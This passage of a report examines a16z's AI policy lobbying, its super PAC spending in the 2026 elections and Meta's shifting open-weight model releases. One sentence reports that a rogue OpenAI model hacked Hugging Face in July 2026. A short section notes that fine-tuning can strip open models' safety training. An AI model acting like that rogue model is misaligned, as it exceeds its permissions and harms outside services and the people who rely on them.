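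The firm has also made a legal argument that could help challengers of state AI laws. In *The Evidence Gap*, a16z officials Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) discuss the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits a state's power to burden business outside its borders. Judges applying it have to compare a law's costs with its benefits, and Ramaswamy and Perault complain that courts almost never have the data to do this well.

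In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Perault called parts of the plan "really encouraging and exciting", and was pleased that the plan contained few rules on development. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

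Supporters of AI safety laws had mixed feelings about such bargains. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) wrote that another proposal, the Great American AI Act, was the best federal framework yet for the safety of advanced models, but that its sweeping preemption made it "net-negative as written".

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the state of the fight in late November. Obernolte and Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers only developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, a scale far beyond the means of most startups. The original text would have barred states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", under which federal law sets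 a minimum and more protective state laws survive. That would leave a16z without the single standard it has sought since 2025. States have kept legislating, and Connecticut enacted a broad AI law in 2026 over the industry's objections.

### How Leading the Future works

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It launched in August 2025, backed mainly by a16z and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Fortune (2025) reported that it had a planned budget of $100 million and would support friendly candidates in both parties, in state and national elections, and oppose those it saw as holding AI back.

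The main committee mostly funds other groups. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, it had reported no direct spending on races by early June 2026. It gives money to a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican one, American Mission, which buy the advertising, and to an advocacy group called Build American AI. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that each party arm received $10 million in the second quarter. Having separate arms lets the network appeal to voters of each party under a different name.

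Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings show that a16z's founders had personally contributed $50 million by March 31, 2026, two-thirds of the $75.5 million the main committee had raised. NOTUS reports that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025, as did Brockman and his wife, Anna. The founders gave another $25 million between them in early 2026. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network claims a total of more than $140 million, which includes its affiliated groups.

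Some of the spending is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules.

a16z and its partners also give to ordinary party committees. The donation tracker Follow the Crypto lists $479,534 for the Senate Republicans' campaign committee and $188,600 for the Democrats' equivalent in the 2026 election cycle. The firm lobbies Congress directly as well. Federal lobbying reports give a single quarterly total for all subjects, so they can't show how much of a16z's lobbying concerns AI and how much concerns cryptocurrency or defence.

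### Rival networks and Meta's committees

The main opposing network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from the AI developer Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that the money not go to elections. A smaller group, the Guardrails Alliance, describes itself as workers and activists who want tighter rules.

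Meta runs its own committees, which concentrate on state politics. In 2025 it created the American Technology Excellence Project, which works in several states, and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. By early 2026 it had committed about $65 million to state races. Leading the Future has spent most heavily on Congress, which it hopes will override state laws. Meta's committees try to elect state politicians who would not pass such laws. The two efforts complement each other, but that is not evidence that Andreessen coordinated them or had any part in Meta's.

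### The 2026 elections

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on the safety of advanced AI models. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the network spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat, and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's analysis of FEC records puts the two networks' combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries.

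Bores lost, which was the result Leading the Future had spent money to get. But his loss is hard to call a victory for a16z's policy, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. It also doesn't show that the advertising decided the race, since more outside money was spent supporting Bores than opposing him.

After the primary, the network became cautious and spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The competitive race it spent the most on was for the Senate in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham. Stan puts that spending at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". White also records $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican who won her primary in North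 Carolina and then lost to the Democratic incumbent.

Spending on safe seats can make a super PAC look more powerful than it is. Leading the Future copied the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that a16z also helps fund. Fairshake boasted that it had backed the winner in about 92% of its races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

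Donations to likely winners can still buy goodwill, and the threat of a costly campaign may keep some politicians from proposing AI rules, though nobody can measure that effect. But the elections probably weakened the threat. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, and even OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Public First also had failures, including the Bores race. Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million left.

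### A seat at the Pentagon and silence on Trump's controls

By then the administration Andreessen had supported was moving towards more oversight of AI. In the spring of 2026, officials grew alarmed at the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in May industry figures talked the president out of an order. On June 2 he signed an order asking companies to share new models with the government for up to 30 days before a wider release.

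The order is formally voluntary, and NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points to a clause that rules out "mandatory governmental licensing". But by late June the administration had cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system.

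That is close to what Andreessen and Horowitz had accused Biden of planning. Masnick found no public objection from either of them. Andreessen published a long satirical post on X in June, but according to Coinlive it mocked both opponents and supporters of AI regulation. Zuckerberg was more direct and publicly appealed for open models in August.

Also in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth appointed Andreessen to the Defense Policy Board, a 13-member panel that advises the Pentagon's civilian leaders on strategy and on which technologies the military should buy. Stanciuc notes that the appointment is legal, but that a16z has invested billions in businesses that Pentagon decisions on these matters affect, and that Andreessen's financial disclosure is not public. The board doesn't write AI law, but the seat gives Andreessen regular access to officials who are major buyers of AI.

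He may have stayed silent to keep that access, or he may have objected in private. In either case, the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 show the limits of a16z's influence over the president it supported. That support also did not spare the firm the Justice Department's inquiry into its partners' board seats.

### Whom does a16z speak for?

Masnick, who writes for the technology policy site Techdirt, thinks Andreessen's claim to defend startups "always rang hollow" because he sits on the board of Meta, "the most anti-little tech company around". Neither Andreessen nor a16z appears to have answered this directly, but they argue more generally that the firm makes its money by backing startups, so it has every reason to want them to beat incumbents.

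That reply has some force. In its roadmap, a16z asks for public computing power and data for small companies, and for energy policies that don't make startups pay for the largest data centre operators, which include Meta. But on the most contested laws, a16z and Meta have agreed. Both opposed SB 1047, and CCIA, whose members include Meta, also wants federal preemption. SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act also set their thresholds so high that most startups would have no direct duties under either. On those bills, a16z's argument about compliance costs helps large developers far more clearly than small ones. Its best argument for startups is indirect and concerns access to open-weight models.

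Tyler Johnston argues that the investments of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) explain its AI policy. Johnston leads the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, and his article appeared in its publication, Model Republic. The article examines 18 a16z investments. One is Doublespeed, which received $1 million from the firm and runs thousands of fake social media accounts so that AI-generated advertisements look like posts by real people. Johnston argues that companies like these would profit from the weak rules a16z favours. The firm did not respond to his request for comment.

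The Midas Project chose the 18 companies because they were notorious, so they aren't a representative sample of a16z's portfolio. The firm also says it wants existing law to cover fraud and deception carried out with AI, and such law could apply to some of these businesses. In the roadmap, it answers the broader charge by pointing out that its funds last 10 to 20 years, so it needs products people will still trust by then. But a long-lived fund can sell a stake early. a16z also owns shares in several developers of large models, so it has reason to dislike rules on AI development even if every company it backs behaves well.

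## Did Andreessen's views shape Meta's policy on releasing its models?

Meta published the weights of its Llama models from July 2023, switched to a closed model in April 2026 and partly returned to open weights later that year. Andreessen sat on its board throughout and publicly supported open release. But published accounts of these decisions don't describe him as having a role in them, and the changes fit Meta's business interests better than they fit his views.

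### From a leak to a strategy

Meta was cautious with its first LLaMA model because an earlier release had gone badly. In November 2022 it released Galactica, a chatbot trained on scientific texts, which cited papers that did not exist and described the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta shut it down after three days. When Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, it gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them and offered no commercial licence. Someone leaked the full model within weeks, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop copies from spreading.

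Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, describes this history and how Meta chose a different course for Llama 2. So many developers asked for an open version that Meta's leaders began to debate releasing one in weekly calls. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist, and Joelle Pineau, who ran the AI research lab, argued that outside developers would improve an open model faster and more cheaply. Other executives asked how Meta could charge for something it had given away, and what would happen if someone used the model for hacking. LeCun says Zuckerberg made the final decision to release an open version.

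Meta released Llama 2 on July 18, 2023, free for research and commercial use. The licence restricted companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which mainly meant Meta's largest competitors. Meta kept the training data private.

Andreessen backed the release by signing a statement of support that Meta (2023) published. Horowitz and five other people from a16z also signed. The list of signatories gives Andreessen's position at a16z but not his seat on Meta's board. It also omits the board seats of Drew Houston of Dropbox and Tony Xu of DoorDash, although it identifies another signatory as a former Facebook vice president. The signature is good evidence that Andreessen agreed with the decision, but not that he helped make it.

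Zuckerberg made his fullest case for openness in his July 2024 letter *Open Source Is the Path Forward*. That December, Manohar Paluri, a Meta vice president, told a conference held by Fortune (2024) that it was "ridiculous" to imagine keeping AI behind a programming interface.

### The closed turn and the partial return

Llama then fell behind. Meta released the first Llama 4 models in April 2025 but delayed the largest, Behemoth, by months. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg shares a confusing vision for AI 'superintelligence'* cites a CNBC report that Llama's problems had led Zuckerberg to question whether Meta's AI should stay open. At the end of July 2025, he published a statement on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. In a passage reproduced by VentureBeat, he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we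 choose to open source".

Meta had meanwhile hired a new research team, Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*, it began to favour proprietary models that it could charge for. Meta launched the team's first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, and kept the weights private.

On August 10 Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, its first open model in more than a year. The model has 30 billion weights and can run on a personal computer with one graphics card. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) describes the licence as "permissive". The same day, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay in which he called on the US government to lower regulatory barriers to open models. He told Axios that he worried more about centralization than about any of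 the specific risks others were discussing (*Zuckerberg*, 2026). Meta also promised to publish the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark 1.2, in the "coming weeks".

Meta kept that promise on October 15, just over nine weeks later. It named the release Muse Spark Open, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that it is version 1.2. The model has 816 billion parameters. Its licence appears more restrictive than Glimmer's. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model free.

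By then Meta had better models whose weights it did not publish. It had released Muse Spark 1.3 on September 2 without deciding whether to open it (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Meta did not mention 1.3 when it announced Muse Spark Open. Three days before that announcement, it had launched its most capable models through its API and coding tool (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). In late 2026, Meta therefore sold access to its best models and published the weights of smaller or older ones.

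### Who gains from open weights

Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that giving Llama away "doesn't undercut our revenue" the way it would for a company that sells access to models. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, after years of Apple and Google setting the rules for Meta's phone apps.

Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, told Goldman that Zuckerberg could stop one or two companies from controlling AI by "commoditizing the market", which means making AI models so interchangeable that nobody can charge much for them. That would hurt OpenAI more than Meta, which could still use the models to improve its apps and advertising. But the gain was hard to measure, and Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, called Meta's reasons for giving Llama away "the big puzzle".

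The case for open release weakened once Meta had models of its own to sell. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that commoditization would be "disastrous for frontier lab margins", and Meta now hopes to earn such margins itself. Publishing only older or smaller models lets Meta put pressure on competitors' prices without giving away its best product.

a16z has different reasons. The startups it funds can build on a free model without training one or paying for each use. Databricks, where Horowitz is a director, offered Llama 3.1 to its customers in July 2024. The firm also owns stakes in companies that publish weights themselves:

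- Mistral released its open model Mixtral in December 2023.
- OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025.
- xAI has published versions of its Grok models.

These companies benefit from laws that allow open release, but they also compete with Llama and Muse. This gives a16z a clear interest in keeping open weights legal, but a less clear interest in Meta releasing its own.

Since his first 2023 essay, Andreessen has argued that open models prevent a cartel of large companies. TBPN Digest's *Marc Andreessen on AI product strategy, open source risks, Apple's innovator's dilemma* (2025), a summary of an interview, suggests that his demands had become fairly modest by August 2025. He said that a year earlier he had been "very distressed" about whether open-source AI would remain legal in the United States, but that this battle was now largely won. He welcomed OpenAI's open models and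 Musk's commitment to publish older versions of Grok. He also considered it acceptable for open models to trail the best closed ones by about six months.

The interview took place a week after Zuckerberg warned about the need to be careful. Andreessen mentioned his seat on Meta's board, but the summary includes no objection from him to the company's new position.

### The safety dispute

A developer cannot recall weights after publishing them, as Meta found after the 2023 leak. It also cannot preserve the model's safeguards, because users can train the model further until it answers requests it used to refuse. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and said the model met its thresholds for release. But Meta also recommends software for customizing the model, and a user could apply the same methods to weaken the safety training.

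Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge in 2023 that within a few years it would be "completely obvious" that open-sourcing AI was unwise, as Fortune (2023) reported. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major funder of AI safety work, does not oppose open models in general, but told Goldman he did not think it appropriate "to keep releasing ever more powerful versions".

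Supporters reply that openness lets outsiders find and fix problems. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* says openness also helps regulators monitor AI and lets new developers enter the field. The argument that openness helps defence gained support in July 2026, after a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work.

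Weights alone allow only limited scrutiny. Andreessen said in the 2025 interview that without seeing a model's training data, nobody can check what instructions or restrictions it has absorbed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

### Beating China with models China can download

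Releasing models openly is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's aim of beating China. Goldman cites a November 2024 Reuters report that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama.

The usual defence of releasing models freely is that developers will build on the best free model available, so if American companies withhold theirs, Chinese companies will set the standard. Zuckerberg argued in August that delaying American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead. He also defended distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Chinese developers can use distillation to learn from closed American models, so keeping weights private only partly protects an American lead.

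Chinese companies dominated open models by then. A timeline in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists seven important releases up to July 2024, four of them from Meta. Of the ten it lists from January 2025 to August 2026, nine are Chinese.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days each open model came after the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on an index of AI capabilities.

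| Open-weight model | Country | Weights published | Days behind closed models at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | US | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | US | December 2026 | 175 |

On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The true gaps may be larger, because laboratories could have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

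These figures make the tension in Andreessen's position less serious for now, since a Chinese laboratory has little to gain from an American open model that is weaker than Kimi. They also give American startups that want the best free model a reason to choose a Chinese one. But if Meta regained the lead in open models, Chinese companies could download its models on the day of release. Andreessen's aims would then conflict more sharply, and he has not said which he would put first.

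### Influence, shared interests or business

Meta's move toward closed models counts against the idea that Andreessen's views determined its policy. If they had, Meta should have kept releasing its models openly for as long as he remained a director and held those views. Zuckerberg announced his more guarded position in July 2025, a month after Meta created the risk and strategy committee, on which Andreessen sits.

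Andreessen might have lost the argument or changed his mind. The partial return fits his 2025 view that open models can reasonably lag by six months. But he expressed that view after Zuckerberg became more cautious, so he may have been adapting to what Meta and other companies were already doing.

The timing in 2023 makes Andreessen's influence a little more plausible, because his first essay appeared on June 6, while Meta was deciding what to do with Llama 2. But people inside Meta had supported openness for much longer. LeCun asked Zuckerberg about it before joining in 2013, and Zuckerberg replied that Facebook already open-sourced its platform software.

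Shared interests explain why Andreessen and Meta agreed in 2023 and 2024, even if neither persuaded the other. Free models helped a16z's startups, and Meta had little to lose by supplying them. If this explanation is right, the two should disagree when their interests differ, which is roughly what happened when Meta wanted to charge for its models. Meta's partial return to open release brought their positions closer again, and both still want few legal restrictions on it.

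The business explanation fits the whole sequence best. Under it, Meta would give models away while it was behind and had none to sell, close them once it hoped to charge, and later publish those that did not threaten its best product. People can find a business reason for almost any company policy after the fact, so the fit is not proof. But Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that openness suited Meta because it did not sell access to models, and the policy changed as Meta prepared to start selling it.

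Safety may also have played a part, since Zuckerberg gave it as a reason for caution in 2025. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in October 2026 Meta published a later version of the model it had kept closed in April.

The direct evidence also points to Zuckerberg, who controls most of the shareholder votes. LeCun credits him with the Llama 2 decision, and Goldman's account of the debate names executives but no outside director. Zuckerberg consulted widely, so he could have spoken to Andreessen. Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026) describes the board's oversight of AI but not what any individual director contributed. Neither these accounts nor any known testimony shows what Andreessen told Zuckerberg about releasing models, or whether Andreessen changed any decision.

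Andreessen may have a more formal role in future. Zuckerberg said in August that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases met them. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence* notes that the board, not Zuckerberg, would hold this power. As one of eleven independent directors, Andreessen would have a say in the criteria, though Zuckerberg could still decide which of the models that met them to publish.
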